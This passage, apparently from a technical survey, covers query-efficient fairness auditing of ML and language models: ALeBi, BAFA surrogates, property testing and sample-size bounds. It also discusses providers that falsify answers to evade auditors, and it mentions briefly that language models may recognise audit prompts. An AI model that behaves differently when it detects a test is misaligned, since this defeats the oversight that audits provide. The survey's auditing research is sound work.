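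The paper also gives an example meant to show that a probe can be much easier to learn than the model behind it, but the example shows no such advantage. The lender's model uses two features and a straight boundary through the origin, and the auditor may pair each applicant only with the one whose features are rotated by 90 degrees. The inter-group star number is then 3, which the paper contrasts with an unlimited star number for the boundaries themselves. The unlimited figure applies to lines in any position, which can separate any one applicant on a circle from the rest. A line through the origin can only rotate, and the first applicant it meets in each direction limits how far it can turn, so the star number for these boundaries is 2, lower than the 3 for probes.

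Any advantage would also disappear if the auditor could pair applicants freely. Ajarra and Basu note that a boundary through the origin always gives an applicant and their exact opposite different decisions, so pairing the two reveals the decision on each. The probe is then at least as hard to learn as the model, and with three or more features its star number is infinite. They conclude that a probe is learnable only if its star number is finite, but their own upper bound contradicts this, because n queries are enough whenever D is finite. An infinite star number means only that choosing the queries carefully isn't guaranteed to help.

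### When the bound beats plain sampling

If a probe gets a pair's difference wrong, the error can be as large as 2, so a probe that is wrong on a share η of pairs can misestimate the gap by up to 2η. For a tolerance of 0.05, the auditor therefore needs η = 0.025. If D and s are both 3, δ is 0.05 and the hidden constants are 1, ALeBi examines 296 pairs and queries about 34 of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, averaging the answers on independently drawn pairs takes 1,476 queries for the same tolerance.

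If the star number is unlimited, ALeBi may have to query all n pairs. That is still fewer queries than plain sampling needs when D is at most 32 for a tolerance of 0.05, or at most 180 for a tolerance of 0.01. These thresholds are rough because of the hidden constants, but they show that the method, like the others that rely on a hypothesis class, suits small models and strict tolerances.

Large models still can't be audited with few queries. A cross-group query with two groups reveals at most two decisions, so such queries reduce Yan and Zhang's lower bound of order min(d, 1/ε²), for a class with VC dimension d, by at most a factor of 2.

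Plain sampling also works with cross-group queries. An auditor can average the differences without knowing the hypothesis class, so a provider can hide individual decisions without ALeBi.

### When the provider corrupts some answers

Ajarra and Basu also consider a provider that watches the auditor's current estimate and falsifies answers to lower it. They assume that the provider falsifies each answer with probability at most p, whatever the pair and the true answer. The robust version of ALeBi replaces each query with queries about R similar pairs from a neighbourhood fixed in advance and takes the most common answer.

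Some of these neighbours may have a different true answer. If that share is at most ρ, each reply is wrong with probability at most β = ρ + (1 − ρ)p, and the number of repetitions is

R = (2/(1 − 2β)²)·ln(2N/δ)

where N is the number of queries without corruption. The paper states the condition as p < 1/2, but the method needs β < 1/2, which is stricter. With ρ = 0.2 and p = 0.4, β is 0.52 and repetition no longer helps.

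In the small example with D = s = 3 and ρ = 0.05, a corruption probability of 10% raises the number of queries from 34 to about 1,000. A probability of 40% raises it to about 26,000.

The assumption about p is the weak point. A lender that favours group A can hide the gap by returning 0 every time the true answer is 1. It then falsifies those answers with probability 1, so the most common reply is also false. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) assumes that platforms alter their responses strategically, and such a platform has no reason to leave most of the answers that reveal the gap unchanged.

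### The four experiments

Ajarra and Basu trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on COMPAS, Student Performance and German Credit data. The German Credit data had four groups. They compared ALeBi with direct estimation by random sampling and with a general reconstruction method. For linear models with two groups, they also compared it with Yan and Zhang's algorithm.

In the first experiment, ALeBi's errors after 1,000 queries were generally much smaller than those of random sampling and reconstruction, though reconstruction had almost no error when it found the exact model in its finite list of candidates. On COMPAS, the error was 0.00002 for ALeBi and 0.00005 for Yan and Zhang's algorithm. Both methods were practically exact, because changing one decision in a dataset of about 6,000 people moves the gap by more than either error. On the student data, ALeBi's error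 was 0.007.

The second experiment averaged the learned differences over pairs with particular feature values to find where the gap arises. On COMPAS, the differences were larger for non-Caucasian defendants with several previous arrests. On the student data, past failures and time spent going out were associated with larger differences between the sexes. Ajarra and Basu warn against reading these associations as causes. An auditor with a large enough random sample of individual decisions could produce a similar breakdown, for example by comparing approval rates within each income band.

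In the third experiment, on copying, ALeBi revealed far less about the model than reconstruction did at every budget tested. The comparison plots how many individual decisions were revealed, which favours an interface designed to withhold them. Counting the models still possible would be a fairer test, since the income example shows that differences alone can identify a model.

The fourth experiment tested the methods against falsified answers on a linear COMPAS model. With a corruption probability of 0.40, the robust version's error rose from 0.019 to 0.021, and the provider never concealed the gap in five runs. Reconstruction's error rose from 0 to 0.074, and the provider concealed the gap in 20% of runs. The error of Yan and Zhang's algorithm rose from 0.03 to 0.05 under a weaker attack, with the corruption probability capped at 0.12.

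The robust result is hard to interpret. With the paper's settings of ρ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula for R requires at least 377 different neighbours per query at this level of corruption, but each neighbourhood contained only 256 pairs, so the algorithm cannot have followed the formula in these runs. It may often have abstained, as it does when it can't make all the repetitions, in which case the small change in error is poor evidence that repetition works.

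### Who computes the differences

Someone has to see both decisions to subtract one from the other. If the provider does this, the auditor has to trust a number that the provider could easily falsify. With an interface built for comparing groups, the provider also learns which two people the auditor is comparing. A false difference of 0 is harder to expose than a false individual decision, because an applicant with a refusal letter can contradict a recorded approval, but contradicting a 0 takes evidence about two people.

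A trusted third party could compute the differences instead, or the model could run on isolated hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* discusses hardware of this kind, which lets an auditor verify that the agency used the declared configuration without seeing it. But either setup could also average the differences over a random sample and release only the average. That would reveal less than ALeBi does, but it would require running the model on more people. The case for releasing individual differences is therefore strongest when each run of the model takes a lot of resources.

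The protocol that Godinot and colleagues proposed in 2026 protects the auditor instead. The provider labels a large set of people, and the auditor reads some of the labels using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that keeps the provider from learning which ones. This makes it harder for the provider to falsify only the labels the auditor reads, but the auditor again sees individual decisions.

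Ajarra and Basu suggest that the provider could build the pool of candidate inputs, leaving out those that would expose sensitive details of the model, while the auditor chooses queries from that pool. A lender could then also leave out the applicants it treats worst. The average difference equals the gap only if the people in the pool represent their groups, so the auditor would need independent data to check the pool against.

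A lender with a public rate-check page has little reason to want this interface. It already gives individual answers to anyone who fills in the form, including competitors, so withholding them from an auditor protects very little. The interface makes more sense for a model that outsiders can't query, such as one a bank runs on its own records, but then the auditor needs the bank's cooperation to begin.

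## Active fairness audits of language models

Companies use language models to score text, such as how likely a comment is to be toxic or how well a CV fits a job. The active methods described so far are hard to apply to these systems, because an auditor who can list every possible income cut-off still can't usefully list the language models a provider might be running. Many systems also return a score instead of a decision, and each customer chooses the threshold above which to act. An auditor would need to know that threshold to measure the demographic parity gap.

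In *Audit Me If You Can*, David Hartmann and colleagues proposed BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), which trains small language models to stand in for the hypothesis class and measures a fairness gap that doesn't depend on a threshold.

### The AUC gap

AUC (the area under the ROC curve) measures how well a model's scores separate two kinds of text. For a toxicity model, it is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. The AUC gap is the AUC for one group minus the AUC for the other.

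Suppose a model scores four comments about each of two groups.

| Comments about | Toxic comments' scores | Harmless comments' scores | Pairs in the right order | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.2 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Group B | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.1 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

The AUC gap is 0.25 because one harmless comment about group B scores higher than a toxic one. A website that removes every comment scoring above 0.45 would remove two comments about each group, so its demographic parity gap would be zero.

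The AUC gap also misses some differences between groups, because it compares each comment only with others about the same group. If the model added 0.2 to every score in group B, the website would remove three of the four comments about that group instead of two, but the AUC gap would stay at 0.25.

Random sampling needs more queries for this measure than for demographic parity. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, the bound in *Audit Me If You Can* is (8/ε²)·ln(4/δ) comments per group. When ε and δ are both 0.05, this gives 14,023 comments, four times the 3,506 that the same kind of calculation gives for demographic parity. Each kind of comment makes up only half of the sample, so a single score can move the AUC twice as far as it can move an average over the whole group. The number of queries grows with the square of that influence. If only a tenth of comments are toxic, the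 requirement nearly triples. Worst-case bounds like this are well above what most audits need.

### How BAFA chooses queries

The auditor starts with a large pool of texts and knows the group and the true label (toxic or harmless, say) of each one. The audit then proceeds in rounds:

1. Query the model on a small seed set, with one text for each combination of group and label.
2. Train two surrogate models that match every score received so far to within a small tolerance λ. Make the AUC gap of one surrogate as large as possible and that of the other as small as possible.
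3. Take the midpoint of these two gaps as the estimate. Stop if they differ by no more than 2ε.
4. Otherwise, query the texts on which the two surrogates' scores differ most, and return to step 2.

In the example above, suppose the auditor has queried every comment except the harmless one about group B that scores 0.5. A score above 0.8 would make the AUC gap 0.5, and a score below 0.3 would make it 0. One surrogate might therefore score the comment at 0.9 and the other at 0.2. These scores are far apart, so the auditor queries that comment and finds that the gap is 0.25.

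The surrogates in the experiments were versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers set λ to 0.01 and queried 16 texts per round for 75 rounds. AUC changes in jumps when two scores swap places, so they trained the surrogates on a smooth approximation of it. They also favoured texts from combinations of group and label that they had undersampled in earlier rounds.

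The two surrogates play the same role as the extreme models in Yan and Zhang's algorithm. That algorithm also plans its queries from a guess of the provider's model, and here a good guess takes many queries. Hartmann and colleagues found that a BERT model needed 500 to 750 queries before its AUC gap matched that of the system it was copying. BAFA uses the surrogates only to rank texts by disagreement, which works with less accurate copies.

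### Results for hate speech and biographies

For one case study, the researchers built a biased hate-speech classifier by training HateBERT, a relative of BERT, on posts with randomly flipped toxicity labels. They flipped labels much more often for posts about Black people than for posts about white people. The classifier had an AUC gap of about 0.14 on some 50,000 comments from news sites.

The other case study used GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The model divided 100 points among 28 occupations for each of 50,000 short biographies. The researchers used the points for "professor" as the score and compared men's scores with women's. The true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045.

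They ran each method with 20 random seeds. The table gives the number of queries at which the average error across runs first fell below ε, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. "Surrogates only" keeps BAFA's two surrogates but uses stratified sampling to choose queries. "Bayesian optimisation only" drops the surrogates and uses a statistical model of the texts to choose queries.

| Case study | ε | BAFA | Surrogates only | Bayesian optimisation only | Stratified sampling |
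|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.02 | 144 (98–190) | 457 (320–594) | 1,204 (864–1,544) | 5,956 (1,268–7,652) |
| Hate speech | 0.05 | 80 (58–102) | 137 (102–172) | 356 (240–472) | 452 (164–676) |
| Biographies | 0.02 | 340 (248–432) | 512 (380–644) | 772 (580–964) | 1,748 (564–3,060) |
| Biographies | 0.05 | 148 (108–188) | 210 (158–262) | 100 (72–128) | 212 (4–324) |

The headline result is in the first row, where BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling, but the confidence intervals are wide. Comparing the top of BAFA's interval with the bottom of stratified sampling's gives a factor of about 7 for hate speech and only 1.3 for biographies.

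Most of the reduction in queries came from the surrogates. In the first row, adding surrogates to stratified sampling cut the number of queries by a factor of 13, and choosing the queries actively cut it by a further factor of 3. For biographies at the same tolerance, the factors were 3.4 and 1.5.

The last row is a very weak test because the true gap was at most 0.045. An auditor who reported a gap of zero without making any queries would have been within 0.05 of the true value. Bayesian optimisation alone beat BAFA in that row, and the interval for stratified sampling begins at four queries, the size of the seed set.

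BAFA also started badly on the biographies. After 100 queries its average error was 0.098, compared with 0.058 for stratified sampling. By 250 queries it was ahead, at 0.022 against 0.043, but after 1,000 queries its error was still 0.018, while Bayesian optimisation alone had reached 0.012. The gap being measured may be as small as 0.02, so an error of 0.018 could be nearly as large as the gap itself. BAFA did better in the hate-speech audit, where its error was 0.010 after 1,000 queries, but HateBERT is an unusually easy target for a BERT surrogate.

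### Why the interval is not a proved bound

The interval between the two surrogates' gaps contained the true gap 95.4% of the time in the hate-speech audit, but only 33.3% of the time in the biography audit. The true gap lay outside the interval by an average of 0.0095, which is within the stricter tolerance but is between a fifth and a half of the true gap.

Yan and Zhang's guarantee requires that the hypothesis class contain the provider's model and that the auditor find the true extremes. BAFA can't ensure either condition. There may be no BERT model that matches GPT-4.1-mini to within 0.01 on every biography. The surrogates use only the first 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each text, so they give the same score to two biographies that differ only after that point.

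Training can also miss the extremes. A network with 110 million parameters can fit a few hundred scores in a huge number of ways, so the true extremes probably stay far apart long after the trained surrogates have moved close together. Tuning experiments on a version of BAFA that adds Bayesian optimisation show how much the interval depends on training. The final interval averaged 0.009 wide with eight training passes per round and 0.139 with ten. The average error with eight passes was 0.022, more than twice the width of the interval.

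The auditor also cannot rely on sampling theory, because the queried texts are not a random sample. The AUC gap among texts chosen for disagreement may differ from the gap in the whole pool. Hartmann and colleagues give the midpoint of the interval as BAFA's estimate, but they also write in their appendix that every method reports the gap among the queried texts, and selecting texts this way would bias that gap. When the surrogate and the audited model have different architectures, they advise treating the interval as a practical indicator of uncertainty, without guaranteed coverage.

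The researchers did not use the stopping rule in their experiments. They counted queries until the error was small, which they could do because they knew the true gap. In the tuning runs for the version of BAFA in the table, with eight training passes, the final interval was 0.169 wide on average, although the average error was 0.024. An auditor waiting for a width of 0.04 would have kept querying. A real auditor would therefore not have known that the estimate had become accurate after 144 queries.

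BAFA also requires GPU time and more labels than random sampling. At the reported 17 to 40 seconds of GPU time per query, reaching ε = 0.02 took roughly 1.6 GPU-hours in each case study and saved about 5,800 queries on hate speech and 1,400 on biographies. The labels may be a larger expense, because BAFA requires a true label for every text in the pool, while an auditor who samples at random needs labels only for the texts queried. If experts have to label each text by hand, random sampling could be cheaper overall.

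### Correcting for the choice of queries

An auditor can use a surrogate to choose queries without relying on it for the estimate. Suppose the auditor queries borderline texts with probability 20% and all others with probability 5%. Counting each borderline answer 5 times and each of the others 20 times makes the estimated total correct on average. A surrogate that identifies borderline texts poorly makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. One of the baselines for BAFA favoured borderline texts without this correction, and it needed 8,436 queries on hate speech, more than stratified sampling.

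*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to do this with little compute. The surrogate is a language model that sees a few randomly chosen examples in its prompt and needs no further training. Such a surrogate is crude, so the researchers preferred to compute a weighted estimate from the sampled answers rather than fill in the missing answers with the surrogate's predictions.

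*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) divides the pool into strata by the surrogate's uncertainty and gives the more uncertain strata more queries. The estimate stays unbiased, and the method saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget at the same precision. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) used earlier models' answers to predict which questions would be most informative about a new model. They matched the precision of uniform sampling with as few as a fifth of the queries, and their confidence intervals are valid for large samples.

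These savings are smaller than BAFA's best result, though the baselines and the quantities measured differ. All three methods measure accuracy or average loss. An auditor could run one of them separately in each group and subtract the results. This would work for any gap between two averages, including demographic parity, but the AUC gap would need weights for pairs of texts.

Adaptive methods that depend on a statistical model can fail in the same way as BAFA's interval. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) studies language models whose answers to the same prompt vary, which the GPT-4.1-mini audit avoided by using the model's deterministic setting. In simulated audits of two models acting as judges, allocating repeated queries adaptively matched the accuracy of equal allocation with 81% to 88% fewer queries. The method's 90% intervals contained the truth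 in at least 98% of runs, but that share fell to between 13% and 23% with a statistical model that fitted one judge's answers poorly. The adaptive rule had concentrated its queries on the items that this statistical model described worst.

### Audits without a surrogate

Large fixed sets of prompts remain a common alternative. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models, each with yes-or-no questions on 24,024 paired job applications. The only model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, while later models tended to show the opposite bias. That many queries is not excessive, because Singh and colleagues' formula gives more than 17,000 queries to detect a gap this small with 80% power when approval rates are near 50%. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports about 2 billion data points. The researchers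 averaged the results for each named entity before testing them, because at that scale almost any difference would otherwise look statistically significant.

Several auditors can also share the work. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) had each auditor query a language model on its own private texts and send the others only counts of queries and positive decisions per group. Adding up these counts gives the demographic parity gap over all the texts, without surrogates or true labels. Averaging the auditors' separate gaps would not give the same result, because an auditor with few texts about one group gets a very unreliable gap.

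The method is vulnerable to auditors who lie to help the provider. In a test on news comments, adding two false reports to 20 honest ones made a gap of −0.23 look acceptable. Biswas and colleagues therefore limit how many queries each auditor can report per round, and give less weight to auditors whose counts don't fit their own earlier reports. With this defence, no clearly or moderately unfair model passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Audits of models close to the permitted limit were harder to protect, because a small shift can change the verdict.

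Models that write free text produce no score or decision to count. *Lumos* (2025) includes an audit design for this case. The auditor takes two prompts that differ only in an attribute such as a person's gender and adds the same randomly chosen opening to both. A separate classifier then judges whether the two responses treat the person the same way. Each random draw gives one yes-or-no result, so the usual sampling bounds apply, but only for that collection of openings and that classifier's criterion for equal treatment.

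In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let the auditor choose queries freely. The auditor bets that the model scores below a required level on some sizeable subgroup of inputs, using the same kind of wealth process as Chugg and colleagues. In simulations, an auditor who already knew where the model failed could prove it with 15 to 25 cases. Because the auditor seeks out difficult cases, the results can't support claims about average performance or the size of a gap between groups.

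Using fewer queries also does not correct errors caused by the audit's design. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that this design can affect a language model's decisions about as much as the demographic differences the audit is meant to detect. The study covered hiring, lending and emergency triage. In one format, the model ranked four copies of the same profile under names suggesting different races. In another, the profiles also differed in quality so that no single prompt looked like an audit, which matters if models can recognise tests. The GPT-4.1-mini audit used one fixed prompt, so its 20 runs cannot show how much the gap would change with a different prompt.

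## Property testing and audits of properties other than group gaps

An auditor may want a yes-or-no answer instead of a number, for example on whether a lender's model is a linear classifier, as the lender declared, or whether a higher income ever turns an approval into a refusal. Property testing is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how few queries are needed to answer such questions. A property tester is an algorithm that uses few queries to distinguish functions that have a property from functions that are far from having it. For some properties, the number of queries does not depend on the number of possible inputs.

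### What "far" means

*Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, 1998) gives the general definition of property testing. A function is γ-far from a property if it differs from every function with that property on more than a fraction γ of inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. (Most papers write ε for this distance, but in an audit ε already stands for the tolerance.) The tester must accept a function that has the property and reject one that is γ-far from it, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ.

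If a function lacks the property but is not γ-far from it, the tester may give either answer. Without this leeway, the tester would have to detect even a single exception to the property, which might require querying every input.

### The linearity test

The Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld test applies to functions that take a string of n bits and return one bit. Such a function f is linear if it returns 1 exactly when an odd number of the bits in some fixed set of positions are 1. Equivalently, f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y, where addition works bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. These are the parity functions from which the Active Fourier Auditor builds up a model, and they have little to do with linear classifiers.

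Each trial takes three queries. The tester picks two random strings x and y, queries f on x, y and x + y, and rejects if f(x) + f(y) differs from f(x + y), with all sums taken modulo 2. Suppose f adds the first and third bits of a three-bit string, and the tester draws 110 and 011, whose sum is 101. The answers are 1, 1 and 0, and since 1 + 1 = 0, the function passes this trial.

A linear function passes every trial. Suppose f differs from the nearest linear function on a share γ of strings, called exceptions. Two exceptions in one trial cancel out, so a trial fails exactly when one or three of the queried strings are exceptions. Any two of the three strings are independent, so a trial fails with probability at least 3γ − 6γ². For a function 10% away from linear, this bound is 24%. The chance of passing 11 trials is then below 5%, so 33 queries are enough to reject the function with 95% probability.

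This bound doesn't help with functions very far from linear, because it falls to zero at γ = 1/2. *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, by Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, uses Fourier analysis to prove a simpler bound, that a trial fails with probability at least γ. At a distance of 10%, the simpler bound requires 29 trials, or about 90 queries. The paper also proves that a function at least 25% away from linear fails at least 35% of trials, so seven trials are enough to reject it.

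None of these numbers depends on n. Learning which linear function it is takes at least n queries, because each answer gives only one equation for n unknowns. For 1,000-bit strings, that is at least 1,000 queries, compared with 33 for the test.

### What a pass leaves open

If someone takes a linear function on 30 bits and changes its output on one string, each three-query trial has about a 3 in a billion chance of querying that string. The function is no longer linear, but it will almost certainly pass as many trials as an auditor could realistically run. A failed trial proves that a function is not linear, and anyone can check the result by repeating the three queries.

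The exceptions may also be concentrated in one group. A lender's model could refuse every member of a group that makes up 7% of applicants and follow the declared rule for everyone else. It would differ from a model that always follows the rule on at most 7% of applicants, so a tester with γ = 0.1 might accept it.

Goldreich and colleagues argue that it can be fine to accept a nearly correct object because it will be easy to correct later. That makes sense for an engineering design, one of their examples. A lender would also have few decisions to change, but someone would first have to find them, and applicants who were wrongly refused would go without the loan in the meantime.

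Goldreich and colleagues proved that for some properties, any tester must query a fixed share of all inputs, however large the input space. They chose a huge set of functions at random and defined the property as membership in that set. A random function is almost certainly far from the set, but its outputs on any 5% of the inputs look much like those of a random member.

### Checking a declared model class

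Manipulation-proof estimates hold only if the provider's model belongs to the declared hypothesis class. Goldreich and colleagues suggested testing this kind of assumption before relying on it. For linear classifiers, the number of queries the test needs depends on which inputs the auditor may query and whether the auditor knows the population. The table gives its order of growth in the number of features, n, for a fixed distance γ.

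| Inputs the auditor may use | Population | Order of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Any, including invented ones | Gaussian | constant |
| Chosen from a pool of real people | Gaussian | between n^(1/3) and √n |
| Random people | Gaussian | √n |
| Random people | unknown | at least n/log n |
| Random people, to learn the classifier | Gaussian or unknown | n |

The second row describes active testing, which *Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2011) introduced because most testers rely on invented inputs. A researcher can test a real patient for a disease, but not an imaginary taller version of that patient. An active tester therefore draws a large pool of real inputs and queries only some of them.

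One of their testers checks whether a model approves people in at most d separate bands of income. Two people with nearly the same income get different decisions only if the edge of a band lies between them. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the auditor compares pairs at most r apart. With d bands there are at most 2d edges, so at most about d·r of the pairs get different decisions. If the auditor sets r in proportion to 1/d, neither this limit nor the number of queries needed to check it depends on d. A model far from every such rule has too many edges and exceeds the limit.

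The test takes on the order of 1/γ⁴ queries. For γ = 0.1, that is 10,000 queries even if the hidden constant is 1. Learning the bands takes roughly 2d/γ queries, or 20d, so the test uses fewer queries only for models with more than about 500 bands.

Blum and Hu (2017), in *Active Tolerant Testing*, pointed out that the tester of Balcan and colleagues may reject a model that a simple rule describes well. A model might need 10,000 intervals to describe exactly but be within distance γ/2 of a rule with 100. An auditor would probably want to accept the 100-interval rule as a good enough description, but the tester guarantees acceptance only at distances of around γ³, or about 0.001 when γ is 0.1. Tolerant testing requires the algorithm to accept every model within one distance of the class and reject every model beyond a larger distance.

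Blum and Hu solved this for intervals by estimating the distance itself, using on the order of (1/γ⁶)·log(1/γ) queries for any number of intervals. With γ = 0.1 and a hidden constant of 1, this is about 2.3 million queries. Finding the best rule with d intervals directly takes about 200d, so their method saves queries only when d exceeds roughly 11,500. The result matters as a proof that the number of queries need not grow with the VC dimension, but the method needs too many queries to be practical for auditing a lender.

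If the population is unknown, testing whether a model belongs to a class can take nearly as many samples as learning a model from that class. Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2020), in *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing*, proved this for linear classifiers, decision trees and several other classes. Suppose all applicants come from a list of inputs, and the lender tosses a coin to set the decision for each input. If the list is so short that the class can label it in every possible way, some model in the class makes exactly those decisions. If the list is more than five times as long as the VC dimension, the decisions are almost certainly far from those of every model in the class. The tester must therefore distinguish a short list from a long one, which is hard because a small sample contains few repeats in either case.

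At least for intervals, this bound applies to the number of people drawn, whether or not the auditor queries the model on them. Blum and Hu's tester needs few queries because it draws a large pool of people. An auditor with many applicant records and a small query budget can therefore make fewer queries than the bound.

Blais and colleagues also found exceptions that could be useful in audits. They include monotone functions, where raising a feature never turns a "yes" into a "no", and juntas, which use at most k of the available features. Testing for either takes far fewer samples than learning such a function.

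Even a tester that needs few queries would give only limited support to an audit that relies on the model's declared class. If the lender's model disagrees with a linear classifier on at most 5% of inputs and the two groups are equally large, its gap may still differ from that classifier's by 0.1. This follows from the same bound that limits the error of an auditor's copy.

### Estimating a gap with a series of tests

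Property testing could in principle measure the demographic parity gap. Yan and Zhang suggest dividing the hypothesis class into slices by gap, such as 0 to 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.1, and testing whether the lender's model belongs to each slice. The auditor would report the gap of a slice that the tester accepts. Covering gaps from −1 to 1 with slices of width 0.05 takes 40 tests.

They know of no tester for such slices. Existing testers rely on regularities such as the linearity equation or the small number of interval edges, and models with a gap between 0.05 and 0.1 have no comparable regularity in common.

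A tester may also accept a model that lacks the property but is not "far" from having it. Among the ten applicants, changing a single decision can move the gap by 0.2, so a tester with γ = 0.2 could accept the lender's model for the wrong slice. To prevent this, γ must be no larger than the disagreement allowed between an auditor's copy and the lender's model. Yan and Zhang's lower bound for flexible models would still apply to better testers, because running the testers on every slice would produce an estimate of the gap.

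### Averages that need true outcomes

Many other audited properties are averages, so auditors can estimate them by random sampling too, but they often need more information than the model's answers. The table gives the worst-case number of queries at 95% confidence.

| Target | What else the auditor needs | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, to within 0.05 | true outcomes | 738 |
| Both equalized-odds gaps, to within 0.05 | true outcomes and groups | 7,012 |
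| Share of similar pairs treated differently, to within 0.05 | a rule for who is similar | 1,476 |
| Robust risk, to within 0.05, with 1,000 variants of each person | true outcomes and the variants | 738,000 |
| Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 | a way to recognise failures | about 30,000 |

Estimating a model's error rate takes fewer queries than estimating a gap between two groups, because the error rate is a single average over the population. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* also defines learning stability, the difference between a model's error rates on two populations, such as the one it was trained on and the one it is now used on. Estimating this difference to within 0.05 takes 1,476 labelled people from each population.

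For equalized odds, estimating the group gaps among repayers and among defaulters to within 0.05 each takes 1,753 people per group for each outcome. If one borrower in ten defaults, the auditor needs repayment records for about 17,500 people in each group to find 1,753 defaulters. Such records exist only for people who received a loan, so the auditor can run out of known outcomes long before running out of queries.

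The same shortage affects active methods, because computing a candidate model's equalized-odds gaps would require the true outcome of everyone in the population. Yan and Zhang leave this case open.

### Similar people and small changes

An auditor can measure individual fairness by drawing random pairs of similar people, querying the model on both people in each pair, and counting how often the decisions differ. The difficult part is deciding who counts as similar. A stricter version of individual fairness forbids favouring a less qualified person over a more qualified one, so the auditor also needs to know how qualified people are.

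If the auditor always pairs a person with their nearest neighbour in a pool of applicants, the same count also estimates the error of a simple copy of the lender's model. The copy gives each new applicant the decision of the nearest person in the pool, so it is wrong exactly when the two decisions differ. Blum and Hu use this to predict the copy's accuracy before anyone labels the whole pool. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 pairs are enough for a tolerance of 0.05, regardless of the pool's size. An auditor could run this check before deciding whether to train a surrogate.

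Robustness to random changes, which the Active Fourier Auditor estimates, is also an average. Robust risk, as *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* defines it, is harder to measure because a person counts as a failure if even one permitted change leads to a wrong decision. If one in 1,000 variants of an application leads to a wrong decision, an auditor who tries ten at random will miss it 99% of the time. Without further assumptions, the auditor has to query every variant of every sampled person's application.

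Knowing more about the model can make these extra queries unnecessary. If approval never becomes less likely as income rises, and the permitted changes affect only income, the auditor can query just the lowest-income variant of each application that ought to succeed. But passing a monotonicity test wouldn't justify this shortcut, because the test allows a few exceptions, and robust risk is meant to count those exceptions.

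### Data minimisation

The GDPR's data minimisation principle limits a model to the information necessary for its task. An outside auditor can't remove a feature from the lender's model, but can give everyone the same value for it. In *Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance*, Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella measure how much this changes the model's outputs. If some constant value leaves nearly all outputs the same, the model hardly needs the feature.

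The lender with ten applicants approves everyone with the seventh-lowest income or higher. If the auditor enters the seventh-lowest income on every application, the lender approves everyone and six decisions change. If the auditor enters the sixth-lowest instead, the lender refuses everyone and four decisions change. No single income entered for everyone changes fewer than four decisions, so the model depends on income. Entering the same group for everyone changes no decisions, because the model doesn't use group.

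Searching over many features and constants takes many queries. With 20 features and ten constants for each, estimating all 200 rates of change to within 0.05 takes 1,798 people and about 361,000 queries. Rastegarpanah and colleagues draw on bandit algorithms, which direct more queries to the options that look most promising. An auditor can abandon a constant early if it changes many decisions.

Because the method tests features one at a time, it can mislead when two of them carry the same information. Suppose a lender asks for both monthly and annual income and approves applicants if either figure is high enough. Setting one figure to zero for everyone changes no decisions, because the other still qualifies the same applicants. Each feature therefore appears unnecessary, even though removing both would change decisions.

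### Rare failures

Goldreich and colleagues used a simple rule to show that testing can be far easier than learning. In lending, the rule might be that the model must approve everyone above a certain income but can treat everyone else in any way. Learning such a model could require querying nearly everybody below that income. To test the rule, an auditor only has to query random people and look for a violation.

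If violations make up a share γ of the population, m random queries miss them all with probability

(1 − γ)^m ≤ exp(−γm)

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives

m = ln(1/δ)/γ

To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 queries, all without a failure. This calculation works for any type of model and any failure that the auditor can recognise.

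Even after a clean result of this size, a lender that handles a million applications a year could make nearly 100 such mistakes. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure and still reach the same conclusion has to plan for about 47,400 queries instead.

Choosing queries can help if the auditor knows where failures would occur. If they could occur only among 1% of applicants, an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a rate of 1 in 100 in that group, and 300 queries to that group without a failure would rule out a rate that high. But if the auditor is wrong about where failures could occur, those queries provide no information about the other 99% of applicants.

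### Gaps in every subgroup

A model can treat two sexes equally and two races equally while treating their combinations very differently. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a population is half black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women in each half. The model approves only black men and white women. It therefore approves 50% of each race and each sex, but refuses all black women and all white men.

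With 18 yes/no attributes, each of which a subgroup can require, exclude or ignore, an auditor who checks every combination has to consider about 387 million subgroups. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, only 4,693 random queries are enough to estimate, for every subgroup, the share of the population that belongs to it and gets approved, to within 0.05. With 50 attributes, the number of subgroups rises to about 7 × 10²³, but the number of queries rises only to 11,724.

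The hard part is finding the worst subgroup among them. Kearns and colleagues score each subgroup by the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate, multiplied by its share of the population. Black women in the example score 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. This score equals the size of the covariance between being approved and belonging to the subgroup, so the worst subgroup is the one whose membership best predicts the model's decisions, for or against. Finding it is an agnostic learning problem, meaning one in which no rule needs to fit the data perfectly.

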